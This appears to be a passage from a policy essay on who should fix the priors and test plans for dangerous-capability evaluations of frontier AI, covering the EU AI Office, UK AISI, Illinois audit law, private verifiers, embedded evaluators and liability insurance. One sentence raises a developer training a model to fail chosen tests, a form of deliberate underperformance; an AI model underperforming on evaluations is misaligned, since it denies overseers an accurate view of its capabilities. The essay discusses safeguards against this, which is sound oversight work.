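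An independent body that fixes the prior also has to fix the test plan. The plan should specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget, when testing stops and what counts as a broken run. It should also require the developer to log every run, and include a prior for the probability that the tests detect the capability if the model has it, preferably based on tests of models known to have the capability. If the developer could train the model to fail the chosen tasks, the body can keep the tasks secret and publish only enough to prove later that it did not change them.

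These objections are stronger against fixing a single permanent prior than against having an independent body set it. Under a reasonable arrangement, the independent body would publish a range of priors with an expiry date and agree on the test plan with the developer, who could record a dissent. The evaluator would report likelihood ratios alongside the probabilities so that readers with other priors could calculate their own probabilities.

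### Who could do it now?

In the European Union, the AI Office is the obvious body to fix the prior. It supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. That leaves room for the AI Office to ask for priors and analysis plans before testing.

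It already has a Network of Evaluators to consult. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) thanks participants in the network's workshops, and its authors come from the AI Office, METR, RAND and the security company Irregular, among others. One author declares an equity interest in Irregular. Such overlaps are hard to avoid with so few specialists, so any panel that set priors would need similar disclosures.

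National institutes have the most relevant technical experience. Britain's AISI runs attack simulations and has published software for Bayesian analysis. But it relies on developers' cooperation and cannot require them to accept its prior or wait for its results.

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and payment cannot depend on the findings (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). California and New York only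 require developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins.

The duties listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) include risk assessments, audits and incident reports, but not priors or advance analysis plans. Developers will have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A summary could omit the prior, and DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles the state to an unredacted audit report. A developer could still promise, in the safety framework that the law requires, to fix its priors before testing. The auditor could then check whether it had kept the promise.

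Other American proposals rely on licensed private verifiers. AI Frontiers' essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by LawAI, describes several. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire verifiers who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. California's SB 813 would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. Its status is unclear, because the essay says it failed in the 2026 session but a 9 September report says it was signed. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. These measures mainly concern who may audit and under whose authority. A verifier's standards could include rules on priors, but the descriptions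 of these measures don't mention any.

Outside evaluators embedded at a developer would be closest to the tests, and they could see internal results and record a prior before each major test. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. But the pledges are voluntary, and neither seems to specify who would choose the priors or when. Access also does not guarantee full publication, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October report.

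### Should developers hire their own referees?

AI Frontiers objects to the private-verifier proposals because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier with strict standards might lose customers to a lenient one. Illinois's ban on success fees does not remove this pressure, because an auditor paid a flat fee still wants the developer to hire it again.

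The same pressure would affect priors. If developers could choose among five verifiers, each with its own published prior, they would tend to choose the one with the lowest prior. Fixing the priors before the test would not prevent this, because developers would also choose their verifier before the test. A public body could assign verifiers to developers or require all verifiers to use the same range of priors.

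The essay instead proposes mandatory liability insurance, under which an insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay for the resulting harm. In a separate article, LawAI compares this with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner has little reason to pay for that benefit. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood saves on claims from all the houses, so it has more reason to pay for prevention.

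Insurance would also make priors partly visible, because an insurer needs one to set its price. Suppose a policy covers a loss of $100 million if a single attempted attack succeeds. After the model has failed ten tests, an insurer with the uniform prior would expect to pay out $8.3 million, and one with the sceptical prior $0.9 million. The developer would buy the cheaper policy, again choosing the lowest prior on offer, but this time the insurer would bear the cost if that prior were too low.

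CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives a reason to doubt that insurers can do this soon. Insurers cannot see which models their customers are running or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify such controls. Insurers would therefore need the results of independent evaluations and could not replace the evaluators.

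Insurers' incentives are also weakest for the most severe harms. An insurer with $1 billion of capital cannot lose more than that, so it has little reason to distinguish a $10 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. If governments made insurance compulsory, they would probably have to set minimum capital requirements for these policies. A public body would then need its own prior for the dangerous capability to calculate how much capital was enough.
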